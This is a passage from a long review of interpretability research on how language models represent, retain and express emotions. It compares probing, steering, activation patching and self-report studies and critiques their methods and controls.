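| Readable at every token | No signal | Difference | Difference |
| Retrieved where it matters | No signal | Little or no difference | Difference |
| Re-created by the reply's words | Signal | No difference | No difference |

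A model could also combine these, in which case the controls would show how much each contributes.

The ranking of the emotions may partly reflect the length of the replies. Short replies end before token 400, so only messages that received long replies are represented at later positions. Suppose 40% of the training states near token 400 come from replies to angry messages and 10% from replies to each of the other six categories. If the hidden states contained no information about emotion, the probe would be most accurate at that position if it always predicted anger. Anger would then seem to persist perfectly, and joy would seem to have vanished. Balancing the emotions among the messages does not prevent this, because replies to some emotions can end sooner than replies to others. Ruling it out would require knowing how many replies of each kind reach each position and how often the probe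 wrongly predicts anger there.

*From Encoding to Generation* used a different measure and found nearly the opposite order. In replies of at most 50 tokens, similarity to the direction for the user's emotion fell most for anger and fury and least for gratitude and hope. Both results can be correct, because a calm apology has little in common with anger but still indicates that the user's message was probably angry.

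### Different openings, identical words

In the Claude study, the test with the "hard" or "good" marriage comes close to the second control. Both messages have the same 20 words after the word that differs, so those words can't re-create the difference. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the late-layer difference in the "happy" vector peaked at "throwing", the third word after the change. It then persisted at a low level through the description of the party and became marked at the colon.

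For this prompt, at least, the opening must affect later hidden states through attention. The pattern is consistent with a weak signal at most tokens and stronger retrieval at a few. But it comes from one pair of short messages that the model read rather than wrote, so it isn't evidence about a reply of several hundred tokens.

The scenarios with two people provide clearer evidence of retrieval. When a word such as "her" reactivated the vector for one person's emotion, the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to store each emotion at the tokens that link it to a person, because the readings would not switch with each mention if it carried a single mood along the text.

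In a conversation, the model also has to distinguish one speaker's emotion from the other's. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. Each set was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, but the two sets were nearly at right angles to each other. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results, so the vectors are not specific to the user or the assistant.

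While the assistant is replying, the user is the other speaker. The emotion vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker, so they could miss the user's anger during the reply even if the model still represents it. Zhang and Zhong trained their probe on reply tokens labelled with the user's emotion, so it could learn the other-speaker directions. But it could equally have learned how assistants respond to angry people. The other-speaker vectors are similarly ambiguous, since they also seem to include the current speaker's likely reaction.

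*From Encoding to Generation* recorded LLaMA 3.2-3B's attention as it wrote 200 short replies in the role of a medical assistant. Averaged over all layers and heads, the user's message received 5.8% of the attention. The system instructions and chat formatting received 44.7%, the start-of-text marker 34.8% and the reply so far 14.7%. Within the message, tokens related to the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. Attention to these tokens was highest in layers 10 to 15, which are among the layers where the study's probes decoded emotion best.

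Retrieval would require some attention to emotion-related tokens, but the figure of 1.89 may have little to do with emotion. The study counted a token as emotion-related if its hidden state at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the emotion's direction. This probably selects more content words like "broken" than function words like "the", and a model may attend more to content words whether or not they are emotional. A comparison with neutral content words would test this. Attention weights also don't show what information the head moved, or whether that information affected the reply.

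### The search for a constant state

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active at every token, even while the speaker talks about something else. They generated dialogues in five conditions, each with a preamble describing a character's emotional state. They then trained a logistic regression on the character's turns from all five conditions to classify the emotion as one of 15. They tested it on a held-out tenth of the data, where chance accuracy is 6.7%.

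| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The neutral topic is the most informative condition, because there the character's words should reveal the least about the emotion. Accuracy is the lowest of the five conditions but still almost six times chance. This could reflect a constant state, or attention could be retrieving the emotion from the preamble.

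The other results suggest that the probe instead learned something about the dialogues. It identified a character's emotion more easily when the character hid it than when they expressed it, which is odd. The model that wrote the dialogues may have had a recognisable way of writing each emotion in these conditions, which the held-out dialogues would share. This would also explain why the probe failed on natural documents, where its readings were very low and its highest-scoring passages had little to do with emotion.

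Sofroniew and colleagues rejected the probe but left open the possibility that a constant state exists, and suggested two ways the model might represent it. The model could encode it nonlinearly, in which case a logistic regression could miss it. Or the model could store it in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention could retrieve it. It would then resemble the stored value for "broken" in the example above, which is always available but almost absent from the hidden state at "the". A probe on the residual stream of later tokens would find it only where the model had just retrieved it.

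This also explains how an emotion can stay detectable for hundreds of tokens without a constant state. Zhang and Zhong asked whether a probe could recover the user's emotion at each position from any evidence available there, such as an apology at one token and information that attention had just retrieved from the user's message at another. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a single probe that would track a speaker's emotion throughout any kind of text. Scattered evidence in a reply can be enough for the first kind of probe to work even when the second kind fails. The two studies also used very different models, so their results would not directly contradict each other even without this difference in method.

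### Traces in the stored keys and values

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a cache can retain valence that the text doesn't show. Since the text normally determines the cache, they used steering to produce different caches for the same words. Their steering vector was the average hidden state for passages about feelings such as contentment and relief, minus the average for passages about feelings such as distress and dread, with the main directions of neutral text removed.

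In each session, the model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. It wrote all of this without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again to build a new cache, and added the vector only during the turns about one of the zones. Finally, they turned the steering off, asked which zone the model would continue in, and computed

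m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone).

To isolate the effect of the cache, they subtracted the value of m for an unsteered cache of the same text.

In OLMo-2-32B, this difference grew with the steering dose across 160 sessions. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the zone and negative steering made it less likely, while random directions had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Most models could still repeat, word for word, the first passage about a zone, so the steering had not simply damaged their record of the text. Berg and Kaiser also tried to trace the effect to the keys or the values, but found no consistent pattern.

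In another version, the model wrote the passages under steering, and the researchers then ran the text through it again without steering. The words alone also shifted the choice in the expected direction. An induced valence can therefore persist both through the words it produces and through stored states that are not visible in the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that, for steering in general, a brief intervention at the start is often enough to change the rest of a reply, but leaves open whether a lasting internal state or the first words are responsible. Berg and Kaiser also cite an April 2026 study by Sauers and colleagues in which brief steering left traces of emotion in the activations hundreds of tokens later.

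These results make the suggestion about keys and values more plausible, but they come from an artificial intervention. Berg and Kaiser set the maximum dose at the strongest level that still gave coherent text, so an ordinary angry message may leave a much weaker trace. They also measured the model's choice without checking whether a probe could read the valence at the tokens in between.

The trace seems to be tied to the zone more than to the visitor. When the same passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them changed the model's own choice about as much as before, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. It even changed the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. Unlike the two-person scenarios in the Claude study, where the text states who feels what, these passages don't link the added valence to anyone, so they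 give no basis for retrieving it for one person only.

### Conversations of many turns

Emotion can build up over several turns instead of fading, as Gemma's frustration did in experiments by Soligo and colleagues. With ordinary prompts from a collection of real conversations, no model reached a high frustration score before the third turn.

Hiding Gemma's earlier replies from it prevented most of the increase, but also removed the keys and values for those replies. The control therefore cannot show whether the model retrieves an emotional state stored at their tokens or continues in the same style.

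Once a text expresses extreme frustration, models tend to continue it in the same tone. In the test where the retrained Gemma often failed to return to a calm tone, no other model did so consistently either. The models were continuing text that Claude had paraphrased, so a model can continue frustration it did not produce. These experiments measured emotion only in the replies and did not track the hidden states from turn to turn.

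*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) supplies the missing memory with an external program that records the agent's affect and updates it at every turn from its previous value. With this record, affect changed gradually and recovered after a hostile disturbance. A control that computed affect afresh at each turn showed no such recovery and no hysteresis (dependence of the current value on earlier turns as well as the present one). This result was almost inevitable, because the control had no access to earlier values. The comparison shows what an explicit record adds, but not whether a language model's own hidden states retain emotion between turns.

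### Contexts of thousands of tokens

A 512-token reply to a single message is roughly 400 words of English, which is too short to test whether emotion persists over a long context. Zhang and Zhong list the lack of longer conversations as a limitation. A long-context test could extend the shared-ending design by placing thousands of tokens of identical neutral text after either an emotional or a neutral opening.

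One example in the Claude study comes from a long programming session in which the model had already used 501,000 tokens. When the model's reasoning turned to how much of its token budget was gone, the "desperate" vector rose and the "happy" vector fell, so the vectors still responded to nearby text at that point. Sofroniew and colleagues did not use the example to test whether any emotion from the start of the session remained.

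Other evidence on long texts comes from models' answers. In *LongEmotion*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) inserted short emotional excerpts into book passages averaging about 30,000 tokens and asked models to identify the emotion of a particular person or organisation. In a second task, models read sets of passages averaging about 4,100 tokens per set and had to find the one passage that expressed a different emotion from the rest.

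| Model | Emotion within 30,000 tokens | Odd passage out within 4,100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.75% | 22.79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.25% | 20.59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.50% | 24.51% |
| GPT-4o | 50.09% | 19.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.34% | 9.80% |

Task difficulty matters more here than length, because every model did much worse on the shorter texts, where comparing many passages with one another is evidently harder than finding one person's emotion. The scores for the longer texts don't show how much of the error is due to length, because some excerpts may be hard to classify even on their own.

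Liu and colleagues also tested a search step that first selects the most relevant parts of the text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the first task from 50.09% to 61.34% and Llama's from 39.34% to 44.00%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 48.00% to 41.59%. For some models, part of the difficulty was therefore finding or using the right passage in a long text.

The question at the end specifies which emotion is needed, so attention can retrieve it from the relevant excerpt at that point. A correct answer after 30,000 tokens therefore shows that the emotion was still accessible, but the hidden states of nearly all the tokens in between may not have represented it.

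## How the emotion represented inside relates to the emotion written

The chatbot in the parcel example can represent the customer's anger and still answer with a calm apology, so researchers have to measure recognition and mirroring separately.

### How often replies mirror the user

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Zhang and Zhong had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B reply to the messages in their test set without a system prompt, with the prompt "You are very emotional." and with the prompt "You always remain calm and composed." Qwen3-32B then labelled the emotion of each reply. The table gives the recall for each emotion, which here means the share of messages with that emotion whose reply had the same emotion.

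| Emotion | Qwen, no prompt | Qwen, emotional | Qwen, calm | LLaMA, no prompt | LLaMA, emotional | LLaMA, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 17.8% | 9.0% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 19.8% | 14.0% |
| Disgust | 14.4% | 7.4% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Fear | 40.2% | 48.0% | 31.5% | 37.2% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| Joy | 80.8% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 60.5% |
| Neutral | 82.7% | 20.6% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 33.1% | 83.1% |
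| Sadness | 56.4% | 94.9% | 51.4% | 49.0% | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| Surprise | 17.4% | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 6.9% | 9.3% |

Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B mirrored joy in 80.8% of cases and anger in only 17.8%, with an average of 44% over the seven categories. When Zhang and Zhong asked the same model to name the emotion of a message, 76.4% of its valid answers were correct, and their probe on its final layer reached 78.7%. The model therefore recognises emotions much more often than it mirrors them, although Zhang and Zhong don't report how often it named anger correctly.

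Smaller models also name emotions less accurately than a probe can read them. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe was 71.7% accurate, while the model's own answers were 51.0% accurate. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was only two percentage points.

Zhang and Zhong report that 58.6% of Qwen3-4B's replies matched the emotion of the message, which is higher than the average recall of 44%. The two figures would be equal if all categories were equally common, so the test must have contained more of the messages that the model tends to mirror, such as neutral ones. This imbalance doesn't bias the recalls, but it does affect precision, which is the share of replies with a given emotion that answered a message with that emotion.

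Angry replies were rare, and only 62% of those from Qwen3-4B and 59% of those from LLaMA 3.2-3B answered a message labelled angry. This precision is too low for Zhang and Zhong to conclude from it that angry replies almost always answered an angry user. Their claim fits disgust better, where precision was 88% and 80%.

Recall divided by precision is the ratio of replies with an emotion to messages with that emotion. Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B wrote about 2.2 joyful replies for every joyful message but only 0.3 angry replies for every angry message. Its high recall for joy therefore comes partly from a tendency to answer cheerfully whatever the user's emotion.

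### What a system prompt changes

Telling the models to be very emotional did not make them mirror users more. In Qwen3-4B, recall for sadness rose to 94.9%, but precision fell from 50.4% to 14.6%, so the judge found about 6.5 sad replies for every sad message. If a tenth of the messages were sad, 65% of all replies would be sad, and about 62% of the messages that weren't sad would get a sad reply. The model's recall for anger fell by half. LLaMA 3.2-3B wrote 5.6 sad replies for every sad message.

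Zhang and Zhong call this a sympathetic shift, which is probably right. The judge's seven labels don't include sympathy, so it may label "I'm so sorry that happened to you" as sadness. If so, the recall scores don't distinguish replies that share the user's sadness from replies that offer comfort.

They also describe the effect of the calm prompt as minimal, because the models already answer calmly by default. This is true of LLaMA 3.2-3B, but in Qwen3-4B the prompt cut recall for anger from 17.8% to 5.7% and for disgust from 14.4% to 3.4%, removing most of the little mirroring of these emotions that there was.

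The paper takes the results from the three conditions as evidence that system prompts change the model's internal emotional state, but the experiment measured only the text of the replies. A prompt could change the reply without changing the representation of the user's emotion. Testing this would require probing the hidden states for the same message under each prompt.

### The last token before the reply

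Sofroniew and colleagues tested when Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins to represent the emotion of its own answer. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one an assistant would probably express. In one, the user complains that the last response was a waste of time. In another, the user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. They measured the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the message and at the colon after "Assistant". They also averaged measurements over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply.

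Readings at the colon correlated more strongly with those in the reply (r = 0.87) than readings at the user's full stop did (r = 0.59). The "loving" vector rose between the full stop and the colon in all eight cases. Changes in the other vectors depended more on the message. The model seemed to prepare a calm answer to criticism and fear, but an excited one to a user who was excited to have just learned that honey never spoils.

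This is fairly good evidence that the emotion of a reply is already readable before its first word. But the correlation comes from only eight prompts, and part of it may depend little on what they say. Hollowell found that some emotion vectors in Gemma give high readings whatever the text. If some vectors always read high and others always read low while the assistant is speaking, the readings at the colon and in the reply will correlate even if neither responds to the message. Subtracting each vector's average over many prompts would remove this effect.

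The colon reading also cannot explain why two replies to the same message differ, because the model's hidden state at the colon is identical each time and the difference comes from sampling. The reading is best understood as a measure of the general tone the model is prepared to write in, at least for the opening sentence.

The "loving" vector rises in every scenario, but a longer example is evidence that it doesn't simply respond to the start of an assistant's turn. In that example, a user sent a confused message about an algorithm that returned "blue values", and the model reasoned about whether the user might be unwell. The vector was below zero for most of this rather businesslike reasoning and rose only where the model considered how to be patient and helpful.

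In other transcripts, emotion vectors change with the speaker. When an overexcited user greeted the model with rows of exclamation marks, the "happy" vector was high in both the message and the reply. The "calm" vector was close to zero in the message but became active at the colon before the reply and stayed active from there.

In another case, a user asked how to increase engagement with a game among young, low-income players who already spent heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" vector stayed active while the model listed the possible harms in its reasoning, was lower during the refusal, and was lower still when the model offered other help. Sofroniew and colleagues chose these transcripts from the fifty with the highest average reading for each vector, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

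### Whose emotion a vector represents

The story-based "angry" vector can miss the customer's anger while the chatbot writes its apology, because Claude represents the other speaker's emotion along separate directions.

The emotions are nevertheless arranged in much the same way for both speakers. Fear is close to anxiety, for instance, whether it belongs to the current speaker or the other one. The model seems to represent this arrangement twice, in different parts of its hidden-state space.

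The copies may also be linked, since the vector for one emotion in the other speaker sometimes resembles the vector for a different emotion in the current speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the other speaker's vector includes the current speaker's likely reaction, which could help the model regulate the tone of a conversation. The representation of the customer's anger would then already partly represent the calm or concern in the reply.

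Unlike these vectors, which are not specific to the user or the assistant, the pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg computed may depend on who is harmed. According to Berg and Kaiser, it responds to harm directed at the model but not at the user.

Suppose a customer insults a chatbot and it answers politely. While searching for a constant emotional state, Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of situations like this, which they call deflected emotion. In their example, a character stays outwardly calm where they might by default express anger.

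The vectors for deflected emotion could represent what the text implies about a character, as the other emotion vectors do, but they could equally represent anger that the model itself is hiding. A useful test would be to place the same polite reply after an insult, after a complaint about someone else and after a neutral question. A vector for deflected anger should be active mainly after the insult, while a vector for the other speaker's anger should also be active after the complaint. A clear result would show how the model represents the exchange, but not whether it feels anything.

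### From the user's message to the reply

*From Encoding to Generation* compares messages and replies along the same ten emotion directions, computed at layer 11 of LLaMA 3.2-3B. It measured

drift = cos(message, d_e) − cos(reply, d_e),

where d_e is the direction for the user's emotion, and the message and reply each stand for an average over their tokens. Positive drift means that the reply is less aligned with the user's emotion than the message was.

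Average alignment fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies, and it fell in 77% of the 200 pairs. This drift was largest for "furious" (0.269), "angry" (0.229) and "devastated" (0.166). It was close to zero for "hopeful" and negative for "grateful" (−0.070), meaning the replies were more aligned with gratitude than the messages were. Of the ten directions, the one for the user's emotion was the best match in 85% of replies for "grateful", 10% for "furious" and none for "devastated".

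These figures describe the text of the reply more than the model's state while writing it, because the researchers computed them by running the finished reply through the model without the user's message. A calm apology processed this way will not register as angry, even if the model clearly represented the customer's anger while writing it. The researchers also took readings token by token during generation, with the message in context, and analysed them separately. Alignment generally declined in those readings too as the reply went on. But these readings use the same directions, so they could miss an emotion that the model attributes to the other speaker.

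The increase for gratitude may simply come from a warm tone in the replies, rather than from the model amplifying its users' thanks. The labels describe the whole situation, but the model received only the first thing the person said about it. One message labelled "grateful" reads in full, "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday", and another, labelled "furious", says only that the person spent five hours baking a cake. The labelled emotion was the best match for only 50.5% of the messages. If assistants tend to write warm, positive replies, those replies could match gratitude better than such messages do, whatever the user feels. Measuring gratitude in the replies to angry and frightened users would test this.

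The conditions of the experiment also limit what it can show. With 20 replies per emotion, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 15%, and the difference between "afraid" (0.140) and "terrified" (0.135) is not meaningful. The system prompt made the model a medical assistant and asked for only one or two sentences, which leaves room for a sympathetic remark and perhaps some advice. A friend or a fictional character would probably answer an angry person quite differently.

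The researchers say that the drift could reflect suitable regulation of the user's emotion or a general preference for positive language, and that they can't tell which from their data. They suggest comparing the model with human listeners. EmpatheticDialogues, the collection that supplied the messages, consists of whole conversations, so one could measure the drift in the human replies to the same opening messages. If people move away from anger about as far as the model does, the drift is normal politeness.

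### Attention to emotional words

The same study proposes attention as a link between the user's emotion and the reply. Emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the message, but the whole message received an average of only 5.8% of the model's attention. In a 20-token message with five emotion-related tokens, each of those five would therefore receive about 0.45% and each of the others about 0.24%. These figures are based on averages over all layers, and attention varies between layers. In layer 13, emotion-related tokens received 7.5% of the attention.

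The study selected these tokens by their hidden states. This method can find words that are emotional only in context, such as "broken" in a complaint, but it makes the result harder to interpret because a token's hidden state at layer 11 depends on everything before it. Later tokens can therefore contain more information about the emotion. They are also closer to the reply, so they may receive attention for reasons unrelated to emotion.

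The task could also have raised the figure. The system prompt instructed the model to rate how emotional the user's situation was, from 1 to 5, after its response. This instruction could have made the model attend more to emotional words than it would in an ordinary conversation, and the study recorded attention at every step of generation.

To isolate the effect of the user's emotion, one could select tokens with the direction for a different emotion, using the same threshold and matching their positions in the message. If these tokens also received nearly twice the usual attention, the ratio would be weak evidence about the particular emotion the model had recognised. One could just as easily repeat the measurement without the request for a rating.

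### What models report about their own emotions

A user or researcher can also ask a model what it prefers or how it feels, and compare the answer with its emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from solving mathematical puzzles to helping someone commit fraud, and had it choose between them. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were at the words describing the activity.

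The "blissful" vector correlated with the scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Much of the strength of these correlations comes from 16 activities that the researchers classed as unsafe or misaligned, such as stalking a former partner. Assistants learn to reject such requests, and the descriptions themselves sound hostile. Without these 16, the correlations calculated from the published values weaken to 0.49 and −0.51, so the vectors still predict the model's preferences among harmless activities, but only moderately well.

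Reports of feelings agree less closely with the vectors. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026), which describes its tests of the new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes automated interviews in which Mythos 5 answered questions about its situation and rated its own sentiment from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.51, just above the neutral value of 4. Anthropic compared the ratings with 57 emotion vectors, read at the start of the turn in which the model gave its rating. The strongest rank correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, including 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated".

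The correlations have the expected signs, but they are the highest values among 57 vectors, and a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in rank. Anthropic examined the interviews where ratings and vectors differed most and found no clear case of the model suppressing a state in its answers. The vectors also became more positive when the question began by explaining that Anthropic's model welfare team was conducting the interview. They therefore respond to the question's framing, and a reading taken after the question may not reflect the model's state before it.

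Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this problem directly in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question and answer before continuing. They computed a direction for each state by having the model answer neutral questions in contrasting roles, such as happy and sad.

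Before the question, the directions were only weakly related to the ratings. Even where the relation was positive and statistically significant, they explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% at the first token of the answer. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding readings fell.

Asking the model about its feelings shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from those at the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last response shifted them just as far, so most of the shift comes from the interruption rather than the subject of the question. The model's ratings of a state were related to the readings mainly when the readings were taken after the question about that state. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that these readings may partly reflect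 the number the model is about to write, just as a probe applied before an emotion label can reflect the label.

The ratings weren't specific to the state being rated either. A rating was more strongly related to its own direction than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8. The models' ratings of themselves were almost as strongly related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not track the state before the question any more closely.

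When the researchers steered the models along these directions, the ratings usually changed as expected, so they depend partly on this information. The models were small by current standards and ran at 4-bit precision, and the directions may measure the tone of the text more than any state behind it. But if a model's rating doesn't match the tone of the reply it has just written, the rating is a poor measure of any less visible state.

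Models also report doubts about such answers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the concern Mythos 5.1 expressed most often was whether its self-reports were valid. The model often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. In the June interviews, this worry appeared in about 80% of Mythos 5's summarised opinions, up from about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic suggests that newer training data may contain more discussion of the problem, and doesn't attribute the increase to greater self-awareness.

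## What happens when emotion representations are altered

A probe can read an emotion from a layer even if nothing later in the model uses that information. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and the first is positive for angry texts and negative for calm ones. A probe will identify anger perfectly. But if every later layer multiplies the first number by zero, changing it has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers therefore test whether the model uses the information by altering its hidden states as it runs.

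### Patching, knockout and steering

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one text, the source, into its run on another, the target. If copying activations from an angry source makes the model label a sad target "anger", those activations were enough to change the answer. In a knockout, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or random numbers and measures how much worse the model does.

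Steering adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + αv.

If v has length 1, α is the distance the hidden state moves. A push of length 0.5 is 10% of a hidden state of length 5, but 1% of one of length 50. Hidden states differ in length between layers and models, so researchers usually scale α to the hidden state's length. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, express strength as a share of the average hidden-state length at each layer, so a strength of 0.5 is a push half that long.

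Any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt the model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. Berg and Kaiser made this comparison in their test of stored valence, described earlier. The random vectors had much smaller effects in OLMo-2-32B, so general disruption can't explain the result in that model.

### Which layers transfer an emotion label

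Tak and colleagues patched activations in ten models while the models answered a question about the emotion of a text. They copied activations from a source text at the last token, over a window of five layers, and counted a patch as successful only if the model then gave the source text's emotion.

In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the whole hidden state had no effect in the early layers but usually transferred the label from about layer 10 of 16. Copying it near the end is bound to work because the last token's final hidden state determines the answer, so patching only the attention or feed-forward output is more informative. Attention patches worked in layers 9 to 11, and feed-forward patches worked slightly later. This order fits Keeman's inference from probes that the two have different roles, with attention acting first. In the other nine models, patching also worked only in a narrow range of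 layers, mostly in the middle.

A five-layer window covers 31% of the 1B model, so the location is imprecise. Patching one layer at a time in that model succeeded less often, but its success rate also peaked at layer 10. Knockouts gave the same location. Replacing layer 10's attention output with zeros, or with a random vector of equal length, clearly reduced accuracy. Removing a later layer's attention output made little difference, even at every token.

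As a control, they asked the model for the first word of a text instead of its emotion. Attention in the final layers mattered most for this task, so the model does not prepare every answer in the middle layers. But copying a word requires much less understanding than inferring an emotion. Asking for the text's topic would be a closer comparison, and the answer might well depend on the same middle layers.

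### Changing how the model judges a situation

In psychology, appraisal theory holds that emotions follow from how a person judges, or appraises, a situation. The people who wrote the crowd-enVENT texts had rated their own experiences on such appraisals. Tak and colleagues trained a linear regression at each layer to predict each rating, and used its weights as the direction for that appraisal. They removed the part of each direction that a combination of the other appraisals' directions could reproduce, much as researchers remove neutral directions from an emotion vector. They then scaled the result to length 1 and added multiples of it to the hidden state.

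At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, increasing pleasantness made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often, and decreasing it made "sadness", "guilt" and "anger" more common. Increasing other-agency, the judgement that someone else caused the event, led to more "anger" answers, and decreasing it led to more "guilt". When the researchers increased pleasantness and decreased other-agency at the same time, "pride" became more common and "joy" disappeared. This fits the theory, in which people feel proud of good outcomes they caused themselves.

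The same changes in early layers had implausible effects. For example, increasing pleasantness sometimes reduced joy and pride. In late layers, the changes had little effect on the answer, even though probes could still decode the appraisals there. Tak and colleagues found that the appraisal directions become nearly perpendicular to the emotion directions by the last layer, so moving the hidden state along one barely moves it along the other.

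They did not repeat these changes with random directions. Random directions would be unlikely to produce the shifts the theory predicts for several appraisals at once, but testing them would show how much of each shift is specific to the appraisal. They also acknowledge that appraisals in the model may be correlated with emotions without causing them.

### Does a patch carry a particular emotion?

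Keeman copied hidden states from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes without such words (patching). In each of the three models with published results, seven of eight patches succeeded when both texts had the same emotion, and all 17 succeeded when the emotions differed. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers only a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then correctly identifies the vignette's own emotion.

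This conclusion contradicts the definition of success, which both the method description and the figure caption give as a shift towards the source emotion. If a patch from a text about rage succeeds in a vignette about grief, the model's answer has moved towards "rage". A success rate of 100% would therefore mean that the patch always transferred the specific emotion.

Keeman's conclusion follows only if success means that the model answers "grief". We would also need to know how often it gave that answer without the patch, because a patch that did nothing would count as a success whenever the model was already right.

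Tak and colleagues' results make the published definition more plausible. In Llama 3 8B, patching between different emotions worked best at layer 26 of 32, where a copied hidden state should already contain the source's answer.

The difference between the two success rates is also weak evidence. If all 25 patches in a model were equally likely to fail, the one failure would be among the eight same-emotion pairs 32% of the time. Finding the same pattern in three models adds little if they all failed on the same pair. Keeman could settle the matter by reporting how often each model named the source emotion, the vignette's emotion or another one, before and after patching. Patches from neutral texts would test whether an emotional signal is needed.

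### Knockouts in small and larger models

Keeman also removed the attention or feed-forward output of one layer at a time and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%. The table gives the number of critical layers.

| Model | Attention, texts with emotion words | Attention, vignettes | Feed-forward, texts with emotion words | Feed-forward, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned (16 layers) | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
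| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned (32 layers) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned (42 layers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Knocking out the attention output of layer 9 in the tuned 1B model lowered accuracy more than any other single knockout, by 52.5% on the texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Tak and colleagues found an adjacent layer to be the most important in the same model, or the same layer if the two studies number layers differently.

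Keeman concludes that identifying an emotion without keywords requires processing spread over many layers, and that larger models spread it more evenly, so no single layer is essential. The results for these models support the second conclusion well, but the pattern may have little to do with emotion. Removing one of 16 layers removes a much larger share of the computation than removing one of 42, so it would probably harm a small model more on any task.

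The results for the two kinds of text may also differ simply because the 1B model is less certain about the vignettes, so that even a small disturbance can change its answer. A layer would then count as critical for the vignettes even if it had no special role in processing them. Comparing vignettes and keyword texts on which the intact model is equally confident would separate these explanations.

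### Neurons and attention heads

While these experiments changed the model's answer to a question about emotion, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the components that control the emotion a model expresses. They gave LLaMA 3.2-3B short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words and had it reply to each event six times, once in each of Ekman's six emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they took the model's activations for each reply and subtracted the average over the six replies to the same event, which removes most of what the event contributes.

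A neuron in this study is one entry in the wide middle part of a feed-forward network. With activation g_j, it adds g_j times a fixed vector w_j to the residual stream. Its contribution to emotion e is therefore

c_j = g_j (w_j · v_e).

Attention heads have no such simple formula, so the researchers set each head's output to zero and measured how far the projection onto the emotion direction fell.

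They then combined the highest-ranked neurons and heads into a "circuit" of about 560 components for each emotion, choosing more from the parts of the model that most influenced its final layers. The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but almost half of their heads. To use a circuit, the researchers removed the emotion instruction from the prompt and added to each component's activation its average change for the chosen emotion.

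They compared this with ordinary steering in layers 11 to 20, where each push was eight times the root mean square of the hidden state's entries, or about 14% of its length. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion. The table gives the share of replies judged to match, on events not used to find the circuits.

| Method | LLaMA 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
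| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% | 91.67% |
| Steering | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% (at double strength) |

In LLaMA, altering the circuits failed to produce the target emotion in about 10 of 2,880 replies, compared with about 30 for a plain instruction to express it. The main achievement is therefore that the method works about as well as an instruction without needing one. The judge knew the target emotion and answered only yes or no, so the scores don't show whether the replies made sense.

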